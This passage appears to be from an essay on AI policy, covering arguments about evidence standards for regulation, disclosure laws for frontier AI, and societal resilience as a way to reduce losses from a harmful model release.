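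Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by insisting that the science wasn't settled. AI companies are well placed to do the same because they fund much of the research and hold most of the data on how their systems fail. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, so a government that waits for firm numbers will tend to act on the harms that are easy to measure. The paper recommends starting with rules that make more evidence available, such as requirements to document risks, report incidents and give outside researchers access.

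The two papers agree more than you would expect from their titles. Neither treats a lack of evidence as proof of safety, and both would make companies disclose more before anyone settles the final limits. The state laws on frontier AI follow much of this advice and also show its weakness, since knowing more about a dangerous model doesn't stop its release. A disclosure law would be stronger if it also stated which findings would trigger further action, so that legislators didn't have to restart the argument each time.

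Reforming institutions, as well as gathering better evidence about models, can reduce the harm from a bad release. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued for such reform in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, and called societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to be transformative and its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations change will largely determine AI's effects.

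In the earlier formula, resilience reduces *L*, the loss from a bad release. If banks could reverse most fraudulent refunds, so that a bad agent cost the retailer $30,000 instead of $90,000, the retailer could release an agent that was 75% likely to be good, rather than needing 90%. Hospitals that can repair their software quickly are also safer against a model that finds flaws in it, including a model with downloadable weights from a country where US and EU regulators can't use pre-release rules to block it. But resilience takes years to build and protects people unevenly, and a hospital that hasn't yet repaired its systems still depends on what developers do before they release the next model.
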